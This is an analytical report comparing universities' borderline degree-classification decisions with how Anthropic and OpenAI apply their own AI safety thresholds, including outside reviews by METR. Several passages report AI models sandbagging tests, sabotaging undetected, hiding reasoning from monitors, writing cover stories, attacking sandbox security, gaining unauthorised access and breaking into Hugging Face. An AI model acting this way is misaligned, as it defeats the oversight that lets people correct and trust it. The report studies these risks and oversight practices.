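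Dickinson also heard of universities shelving good reforms. For example, a university might let students promptly resubmit failed or weak work and count the better attempt, because the second attempt is new evidence of what they can do. This could raise marks because students had learned more. But the university would have to report the change to the regulator, and some universities apparently didn't want to correspond with the regulator about it.

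Dickinson's account is plausible and fits Teesside's experience a decade earlier, but some published changes, such as those at Cumbria and Imperial, have made the higher class harder to reach. A fair test would follow the same universities for several years and compare their module marks as well as their rules.

### Raised marks in New York and Sweden

Studies of school exams give much firmer evidence that people who can raise a mark near a boundary do so. Researchers can detect this from the spread of scores, which should be roughly smooth if the test is fair. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and about 100 pupils should get each score from 63 to 66. If only 60 pupils got each of 63 and 64, while 140 got each of 65 and 66, teachers have probably raised the marks of 80 of the 200 pupils who belonged just below the line. This method, called bunching, shows how many pupils were moved but not which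 ones.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied New York's Regents exams, which pupils take to graduate from high school and which schools scored themselves. In a 2016 version of the study, they estimated that teachers had inflated about 40 per cent of the scores near the cut-offs. New York later changed how it graded the exams, eventually moving grading to central sites, and the manipulation disappeared.

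That change also let the researchers estimate how a raised score affected pupils. The reforms ended the teachers' help for pupils near a cut-off but made little difference to pupils far from one, who had received little help before. The researchers compared how the two groups' results changed, to separate the effect of a raised score from other changes in the schools. A raised score increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but reduced the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 percentage points.

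Dee and colleagues think that raising a score helped some weaker pupils stay in school and graduate, but harmed some stronger pupils by letting them move on without learning the basics properly. In 2016 they found that when a score fell just short, teachers were somewhat more likely to raise it for a stronger pupil, the kind it could harm. Weaker pupils still gained more as a group because more of them were near the cut-offs.

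The teachers need not have been acting out of self-interest. *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York*, a summary of the research, quotes the view that raising scores may have been a "cultural norm" that spared pupils a retake or the loss of a more advanced diploma. A teacher who is only being kind to each pupil can still add to the drift toward favourable results and help to produce a large bulge in the statistics.

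Swedish teachers seem to have used their discretion better. Diamond and Persson (2016), in *The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests*, found the same kind of bunching in national mathematics tests that pupils took in their last year before high school. Teachers tended to raise the marks of pupils who had had "a bad test day" and didn't favour pupils by sex or immigrant status. A teacher who has taught a pupil all year knows something that one test can't show, while most boards of examiners lack that knowledge when they reconsider a student's average.

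Diamond and Persson found that pupils given the higher grade went on to get better grades in later courses and were more likely to finish high school and start college. They were also less likely to have a child as teenagers and earned more at 23. Raising a grade doesn't in itself improve a pupil's mathematics, so the researchers suggest that it changed how pupils and their teachers saw the pupils' ability, and that the pupils then worked harder.

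The study can't quite show that the Swedish teachers were right about these pupils, because the same encouragement might have helped a pupil who had an ordinary day and wasn't very good at mathematics. If a pupil benefited from being moved up, that is evidence that the higher grade was worth having, but only weak evidence that it was accurate. Some of the benefit may also have meant a loss for others, for instance if a pupil with a raised grade took a college place that another would have had.

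A higher degree class is also valuable to graduates. Feng and Graetz (2017), in *A Question of Degree*, compared London School of Economics graduates whose marks were just above or just below a class boundary. Getting a first instead of an upper second raised a graduate's chance of working in a high-wage industry by 13 percentage points and expected pay by about 3 per cent. Getting an upper second instead of a lower second raised them by 8 percentage points and about 7 per cent. Expected pay here is based on the industry a graduate enters, not on individual salary. Since graduates on either side of a boundary were much alike, employers were apparently responding to the class itself, which can keep that value only if universities don't give it to everyone.

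These figures suggest that universities should be more lenient at the upper-second boundary than at the first-class boundary. Missing an upper second seems to reduce a graduate's pay more than missing a first. In the earlier model of marking error, a student with 59 was also more likely than one with 69 to belong in the class above. Moving the student with 59 up would make sense if wrongly withholding the higher class were at least about 1.4 times as bad as wrongly awarding it. The ratio would have to be much higher to justify moving up the student with 69. Yet most universities with a two-point zone use it at both boundaries.

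## How AI developers have used judgement at their own thresholds

AI developers have published only a few close decisions about their own models, so readers have to judge each one separately. In some, the company was stricter than its evidence required, and in others it settled a doubt in its own favour. Companies have also changed the thresholds themselves, sometimes within weeks of a release.

### Stricter safeguards without proof

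In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, although it had not determined that the model required them. The threshold at issue concerned help for people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic said that on that evidence it "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards.

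Anthropic also announced that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. This option partly answers the objection that cautious overrides eventually put every model in the high-risk tier. Anthropic doesn't seem to have needed it, because it reported in February 2026 that it had been improving the safeguards since the announcement.

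OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but put it in the "High" tier for biology and activated that tier's safeguards. By February 2026 the company was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology.

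Both decisions were sensible, and in both cases the company's own leaders had the final say. But each decision demanded less of the company than it might seem, because work on the safeguards had already begun. Anthropic had started building its stricter protections for models it expected to release soon, and OpenAI had described its preparations a month before ChatGPT agent's release. Caution is easier when safeguards already exist, because a developer that has built its filters loses fairly little by turning them on.

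### Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that after a few days of tests and expert assessments it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier if it finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

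OpenAI then paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. It had separately paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on hold for longer, until 28 August.

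The new monitoring system also has a small cautious-only rule. When it raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule suits this situation because a false alarm interrupts one piece of work, which staff can restart once they know more.

In further tests of Astra, OpenAI made a correction like the one for the model that had memorised three answers. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that it had seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI reported on 1 September that Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then watched it break out of a well-defended browser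 and take control of the computer. The company concluded that Astra had reached Critical. The check for memorised answers made the high score more convincing, though it could have given OpenAI an excuse to lower it.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company's framework allows it to release a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, so this was not an override, but it required a large judgement. In tests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra had refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol 59 per cent. OpenAI had also given both models very hard tasks alongside tempting chances to attack the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI at first limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

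However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI points out that Astra did these things under instruction and was otherwise better behaved. That is a fair point, but good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when a model is better at hiding bad behaviour. Another company might have waited longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning and the release.

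In a similar situation, Anthropic maintained that it didn't need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its August risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought OpenAI's pause was a good sign and argued that the aim should be enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a delay of fixed length.

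### Ruling out a threshold by asking the staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Its models already scored close to the maximum on most of its tests of independent work. METR found that the company had therefore based its conclusion mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded with "Yikes". He agreed that the model was safe to release with its existing safeguards, but thought the system for deciding this had broken down and been replaced by "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, he added that every other company's system was worse.

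A staff survey is a defensible way to answer this question. The threshold was about the jobs of the respondents' own junior colleagues, and people who work with a model every day notice failures that a test misses. In the terms of the research on overrides, they have information that the rule lacks.

But 16 people is a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random and had all given the same answer, as many as one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. A larger survey would fix that, but not the more serious problem that the respondents worked for the company and could probably guess which answer would be convenient. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by listing the tasks its junior researchers finished in one month and recording how many the model could complete alone. The survey might then have helped explain the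 model's failures.

The decision mattered less than the attention it received suggests. Crossing this threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to argue in writing that the model would not pursue harmful goals of its own, and Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage. It had therefore accepted much of the extra work while concluding that the model didn't strictly require it. This makes the decision less self-serving, but it also shows that outsiders could learn little about the model from the finding itself.

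Later that month Anthropic rewrote its policy. The July 2026 version has a threshold for automated research but none for entry-level research work, which is less advanced. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter requirements. The old entry-level threshold was earlier, but it had not been easy to measure.

### The autumn of 2026

Anthropic made another pair of rule-outs in September, and one of them had a better basis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains that the model had not reached the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons because it still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Staff had identified these weaknesses before they assessed Opus 5.5, so they couldn't have chosen them to place the new model below the threshold.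 They can also check the next model for the same weaknesses.

The other rule-out concerned automated research. Anthropic's internal measures did "not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". This condition is slightly harder to meet than the one in its policy, which counts a doubling that the company expects but hasn't yet seen, and requires only that automation is a plausible cause. The sentence comes from a summary, where some loss of detail is normal, but a company can make a threshold harder to reach just by restating it from memory.

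Within weeks METR had calculated its figure of 1.97, and in November Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold after all. The September finding may have been correct when the company made it, but it lasted about two months at most. The summary had also left out the part of the threshold that eventually mattered, which was what the company expected from future models.

METR's view of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is compatible with the November determination. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but the pace of progress can double long before that. METR formed this view by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, using ordinary access to the model and some information from the company. The work was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Mowshowitz (2026) was less satisfied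 with how Anthropic had handled the subject, and discusses it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* under a heading that begins "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. In its report on Mythos 5.1, it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. It kept that rating for Opus 5.5 and, according to the news site Help Net Security, for Mythos 5.2 in November. The change was cautious, and the stated reason is a good one. But Anthropic's policy does not require any particular safeguard at either rating, so raising it did not commit the company to any action. It is also hard to say whether "low" is too favourable, because Anthropic does not give a probability for it or say when "low" would become "moderate".

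### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also puts it in the High tier for biology but not for AI self-improvement.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards required by its own framework, and so of breaking California's AI safety law. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the framework requires these safeguards for models with High cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, so a company that departs from its published framework may face legal trouble as well as criticism.

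OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework and that High cyber capability alone did not trigger these safeguards. But it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it released with the model.

OpenAI may have originally intended either reading, but the timing weakens its reply. If a university cleared up an ambiguity in its borderline rule in the letter telling one student her result, other students would reasonably ask whether it had chosen the meaning to suit her. OpenAI could have avoided this suspicion by clarifying the framework before it had a model that depended on the answer.

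The same safeguard came up again after the Hugging Face break-in. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put in place its protections against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had focused on the uses it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. This suggests that the safeguard deserved more attention than it got in an argument over wording, though it doesn't prove that the Midas Project read the framework correctly in February, since the incident involved different models.

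OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex is hard to classify as cautious or favourable. It put the model in the stricter tier, then interpreted that tier's requirements narrowly. A company that controls both decisions can choose the strict tier, which gets more publicity, and offset that choice by being lenient about what the tier requires.

### Changes to Anthropic's rules

Anthropic did something similar with its security rules in 2025. On 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it narrowed the list of people that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The rules had previously excluded only highly sophisticated employees working under a foreign government's control, but now they excluded all insiders who were either sophisticated or under a government's control.

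Anthropic justified the change by saying that, for biological weapons, it was mainly worried about many people getting access to an unprotected model, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated research, it said the danger came from the AI system acting inside the company, which better protection against theft would do little to prevent. These arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic could have made them long before May 2025. Because it changed the rule in the week before the release, outsiders can't tell whether it had improved the rule or found that it couldn't comply in time.

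Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below. It considered the promise needlessly complicated because dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels. It still tested whether Opus 4 needed stronger protections than ASL-3 and concluded that it didn't.

Anthropic's changelog makes it possible to compare these changes with others.

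| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold | Nobody could predict how wide it should be | Looser |
| October 2024 | Made the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive alone a prompt for more testing | These abilities didn't justify ASL-3 | Looser |
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for speeding up AI research | Progress could outrun safety testing | Stricter |
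| March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to states' weapons programmes | To show which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Stricter |
| March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests early | Needless complexity | Looser |
| May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from ASL-3 security | They added little to the risks in question | Looser |
| July 2026 | Ruled that steady or slowing progress can't meet the automated research threshold | The trend might simply continue | Looser |

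The stricter changes mostly concerned abilities that models didn't yet have, while the looser ones concerned requirements that the company was about to face. One explanation is that it's easier to make promises that won't have to be kept soon. Another is that people discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it, which would produce the same pattern even in an honest company. There are exceptions, such as the power to request an outside review, which Anthropic gave its trust in April 2026 with immediate effect.

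The February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the commitment to pause, was a much larger change. Anthropic gave three reasons for it: its test results were ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the later requirements were probably impossible for a single company to meet. For example, it cited the research organisation RAND, which thinks that stopping the most capable governments from stealing a model is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the purpose of the policy.

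The company presented the revision as a step taken before it reached the higher levels. This was only just true, because earlier that month it had struggled to show that Opus 4.6 was below one of the old thresholds for automated research.

Critics were less charitable. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, which thezvi thought was oversimplified but not wrong. He reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises could be trusted. He also asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

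Anthropic replaced some of its old requirements with public goals that it grades itself on. It has promised to try not to weaken a goal "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. Critics thought Anthropic had done exactly that when it rewrote the requirements, and they can cite the promise if they think it does so again.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework so that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first confirm that the level of danger in the world had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

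Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split on the changes, and that several praised OpenAI for publishing the new version voluntarily. It summarised the clause as meaning that OpenAI might now release a "critical risk" model if a rival already had, whereas it had previously promised not to release anything above "medium". The labels aren't quite comparable, because the older rating described the risk left after safeguards and the newer one describes what the model can do.

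The argument for the clause is that OpenAI's restraint protects nobody if the same dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere. The conditions also limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, since it promises to keep them stronger than those of the rival that triggered the change. But if every company adopted the same clause, all of them could end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful one. OpenAI would also judge whether a rival's safeguards were comparable, usually without being able to inspect them.

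Another clause in Anthropic's policy could lead it to strengthen its safeguards in response to competitors, rather than weaken them. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, although it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

OpenAI didn't invoke its clause in its announcements about Astra. The company released its first Critical model by the ordinary route, saying that its safeguards were good enough. The clause may matter less than its critics feared, because a developer that trusts its safeguards doesn't need an exception.

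### What employees told Axios

In November 2026 some of the people closest to these decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed with the companies' public confidence. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources claimed that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. These models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

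The sources gave technical reasons. Models trained by trial and error learn to exploit weaknesses in whatever earns them a reward, including by getting around safety restrictions. The most advanced internal models had also begun to hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

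Anonymous sources may not be typical of their colleagues, and worried people have more reason to call a journalist. But part of their account matches OpenAI's earlier published finding that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning. The sources were also describing models that outsiders couldn't test.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that the company had been clear that it might slow down or hold back, even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. Six days after the article appeared, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

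The point about internal models is sound, and it applies to Anthropic's own practice. In August the company had disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Staff were using both models heavily for programming and producing data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains experimental models it never intends to release. Model 2 never reached a release decision, so it would be wrong to count it as a model held back out of caution. Its main risks arose inside the company.

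### Decisions that nobody announces

Later events help to show how well each decision held up.

| Date | Decision | Direction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without proof | Cautious | It kept improving the safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Cautious | It treated later models the same way |
| February 2026 | Anthropic ruled out automated entry-level research for Claude Opus 4.6 | Favourable | It rewrote the policy that month |
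| February 2026 | OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in the High cyber tier without the disputed safeguards | Mixed | Experts questioned the same kind of safeguard in July |
| August 2026 | OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical | Cautious | It confirmed the finding and released the model within a month |
| September 2026 | Anthropic ruled out a doubled pace of research when assessing Claude Opus 5.5 | Favourable | It determined in November that it had met the threshold |

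No company in these cases overrode a published number in its own favour. That isn't very reassuring, because most of the thresholds have no number. A company that wants the lower tier can interpret the wording to allow it, without having to admit to an exception.

The cautious decisions are also much easier to find than the favourable ones. OpenAI published a separate announcement about Astra's possible Critical rating, but covered self-improvement in GPT-5.3-Codex in a single sentence of a system card. Most of the reasons to doubt the favourable decisions come from METR, the Midas Project and Mowshowitz, so a rule-out that no outsider examined would look like an ordinary release.

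Even modest selection of this kind can distort the record. Suppose a company makes 20 close decisions, 10 cautious and 10 favourable, and the public hears about nine of the cautious ones but recognises only three of the favourable ones as close. Three-quarters of the publicly known close decisions would then be cautious, although only half of the company's close decisions were.

Companies can have commercial reasons to publicise caution even when it is sincere. Announcing that a model may be one of the world's best hackers warns the public, but it also advertises the model. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in the late summer of 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Andrew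 Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's August pause was a legitimate effort, but also that more of its researchers would have left without it.

The decisions that set a company back are the most informative about what it would do under pressure. Turning on filters that were nearly ready reveals little. But in August OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its most important model, and in the autumn Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks. Both companies, then, will sometimes accept a real loss when they are in doubt. Outsiders can't tell from these cases how often either company has gone ahead despite doubts, because each company decides which of those occasions to disclose.

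## Whether written reasons and outside review restrain overrides

Outsiders can judge only the close decisions they hear about, so they can't tell whether a company or a board of examiners had good reasons, or any at all, for the rest. Universities and AI developers use several checks to address this. Few of them can stop an override, but some make a poorly justified one much easier to recognise.

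### Criteria, anonymity and minutes

An institution that publishes its criteria in advance can't easily invent a reason for one case, and outsiders can apply the criteria themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared METR's November findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. But she needed METR's findings to make that comparison, and a published threshold is of little use to outsiders who can't see such measurements.

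An anonymous board sees candidate numbers instead of names, so examiners can't favour a student they like. Anonymity doesn't restrain a department that wants more firsts, because all the candidates are its own students. In a small department, examiners may also recognise a student's dissertation from its subject.

A release committee always knows which model it is judging, but a company could hide the model's name earlier in the review. It could ask staff to rate unlabelled test records from the new model and several older ones. Staff who don't know which ratings affect the release have less reason to skew them.

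Minuted reasons, such as the single sentence Imperial's boards write in a routine case, let a reader check whether a board treated similar candidates alike. They don't show whether the stated reason was the real one, because a board can decide first and then pick from the stock reasons Grayson complained about (improvement for one student, steadiness for another). The minutes are therefore more informative if they also record the best argument against the decision and any candidates the board refused on the same ground.

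A second review body has less at stake in any one department's results, but it sees only the cases that reach it. St Andrews once used a fixed range of medians to send candidates to its Special Classification Board, so nobody could withhold an awkward case. At Anthropic, the executives who want to go ahead may themselves decide whether they need advance approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

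### External examiners and the calibration exercise

External examiners are the oldest outside check on British degrees, but the Office for Students doubts that they can vouch for the final class. An examiner might agree with every module mark of the student with 69, yet those marks give her a first under a rule like Nottingham's and an upper second under one like St Andrews'. Approving the marks doesn't settle which class is right. It helps even less when a university changes its formula, because the examiners' earlier approval concerned the old one. A national review noted in 2015 that external examiners did not consider degree algorithms.

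The regulator proposes a calibration exercise to fill the gap. Academics from outside the university judge whether individual students' work across the whole degree justifies the class. They compare the work with national standards and with the course's own account of what its graduates should know. The university has to include students for each version of its formula and each broad type of subject. Some should be comfortably inside a class, and others just above or below a boundary.

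The university may use its current external examiners but shouldn't rely on them alone. The regulator, the Office for Students, thinks former examiners are unlikely to be suitable because it wants a fresh view. In May 2026 its *Regulating student awards* added that reading the students' work gives the most confidence. If the work no longer exists, the university can use its marking criteria to estimate what a student with those marks probably knew. This is a much weaker test because it assumes the markers applied the criteria correctly.

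The exercise tests the borderline rule itself, which module moderation never does. It also covers students just above a boundary, whom boards rarely reconsider. But its results depend on how carefully the university runs it. The regulator asks readers to confirm whether the work justifies the class awarded, which suggests they will know the class before they start. They would probably be less inclined to agree with the university if they had to choose a class before seeing the one it awarded.

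The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose a fifth of the students whom a university moves up to a first don't deserve it, and the readers recognise every such case. If they read the work of five of these students, they have a 33 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. With twenty students, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Dickinson, writing on Wonkhe in July 2026, had heard of universities running the exercise with tiny samples and their current external examiners, which the regulator's guidance advises against.

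Kernohan made a more basic objection in November 2025, when the regulator published its findings on three universities. All three had to carry out calibration exercises, although the two whose algorithms the regulator objected to had already replaced them, and its modelling had found no significant inflation at Teesside. Other universities with similar rules did not have to do the exercises. He also argued that universities generally trust external examining and that a regulator acting for the government has no historic right to limit its role.

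He makes a good case about fairness to the three universities. But the sector's confidence in external examiners doesn't show that they check the formula. A university that trusts its borderline rule should want to know what independent readers think of the students it moves up.

### Reporting a change of rule

A university must also tell the regulator about any change to its degree algorithm that the university's own modelling shows will increase the share of firsts and upper seconds. It must separately report if it has started to discount the lowest marks or to award the best of several results. It doesn't need permission for these changes, but the regulator will probably ask whether the university considered the official guidance, and is more likely to investigate if the university didn't follow it. If a university breached the regulator's conditions, the regulator would consider its full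 range of enforcement powers.

Prompt reports could let the regulator investigate years sooner. The University of West London introduced its more generous rules in 2015-16, and the regulator didn't open its investigation until 2022. But under the reporting duty, a university has no increase to report if it stops discounting and widens its borderline zone just enough to compensate, or if its markers become more lenient.

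The duty may also discourage good reforms, such as the prompt second attempts that Dickinson heard some universities had shelved. He distinguishes replacing a bad mark through a second attempt from ignoring it or setting it aside because the student was ill. But the regulator would receive the same kind of report about second attempts as about a formula that ignored bad marks.

The regulator could reduce the problem by asking for evidence of what students learned as well as the predicted number of firsts. A university could try the new rule on a few courses, have outside academics read the second attempts, and send the regulator the results. This would take longer than changing a formula, but it would give the university better evidence than a forecast.

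AI developers also report changes to their rules. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy, with a list of the differences, by the day it takes effect. It summarised recent changes to its thresholds and review rules in its August risk report. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to publish material changes to its governance framework and its reasons for them, the same limit as in California law. Under that limit, a company could loosen a threshold, release a model under the new wording the next day, and explain the change four weeks later. A fixed delay between publishing a change and the first release that relies on it would be a better safeguard.

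### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerns the February 2026 finding on Claude Opus 4.6, provides the clearest evidence of what outside reviewers can catch. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR obtained the survey questions and found several problems that readers of the public report couldn't have seen.

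The lowest available answer to the survey's most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought there was a 45 per cent chance would have counted as ruling it out. The survey's title named the safety level in question, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. After Anthropic asked them to clarify, four chose the lowest answer and one never answered the question directly.

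METR had no reason to think that anyone put strong pressure on the five worried employees. But checking only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if every conversation is friendly. If 20% of people change their answer when asked again, asking those five again would remove one worried answer on average, while asking the other eleven might have added two.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. METR began the review on 6 March, after the model's release, and gave Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. METR could get the claim about the survey corrected, but its review came too late to affect the release.

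Anthropic also kept the right to veto publication of a later review, which covered a different part of its August report. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For METR's November research assessment, the company could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose where the redactions mattered. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

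That assessment still revealed a difference between two versions of the August report. Brinsa reports that Anthropic put the acceleration of its research at less than a factor of two in the public version but considered a higher figure plausible in the private one. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can raise concerns about the public version, but the public learned of the difference from METR, nearly twelve weeks after the report came out. In the meantime, Anthropic had again ruled out a doubling, this time for Claude Opus 5.5.

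Closer access may shorten that delay. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", and that the company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the METR team has six people with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

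*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Anthropic's policy forbids reviewers to have a financial interest in the company, or family or romantic relationships with its staff, but has no rule about friendships.

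METR has criticised Anthropic in public more than once despite its ties to the company. The argument about authority is harder to answer. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests during the autumn assessment, and a reviewer who depends on the company for future access has some reason to be tactful.

### When Anthropic must ask for a review

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each declare a report too heavily redacted. But Anthropic determines whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it decides a model has not, it has no duty to have an outsider check that decision, so a mistake could escape review. The trust's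 power to request a review partly closes this gap.

When an outside review of an Anthropic risk report does take place, the chief executive and the officer have usually already approved the report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release. It sends each report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. The company hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

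Each Anthropic risk report must also revisit earlier decisions to use certain models inside the company and discuss whether they still look reasonable. This can uncover mistakes. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, and retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he had been sceptical about these reports but changed his mind because they disclosed alarming things that Anthropic could have kept quiet, provided it wasn't omitting the worst.

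About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the decisions were right, so a poor override with the correct signatures would pass.

### Outside review and the law

OpenAI promises less, since its framework allows it to consult outside experts but doesn't require it to. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face, METR investigated without payment. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* describes METR's access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of the model's work. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR's remit didn't include OpenAI's own investigation. A review of an accident like this one is easier to arrange than a review of a release, because it doesn't hold up a product.

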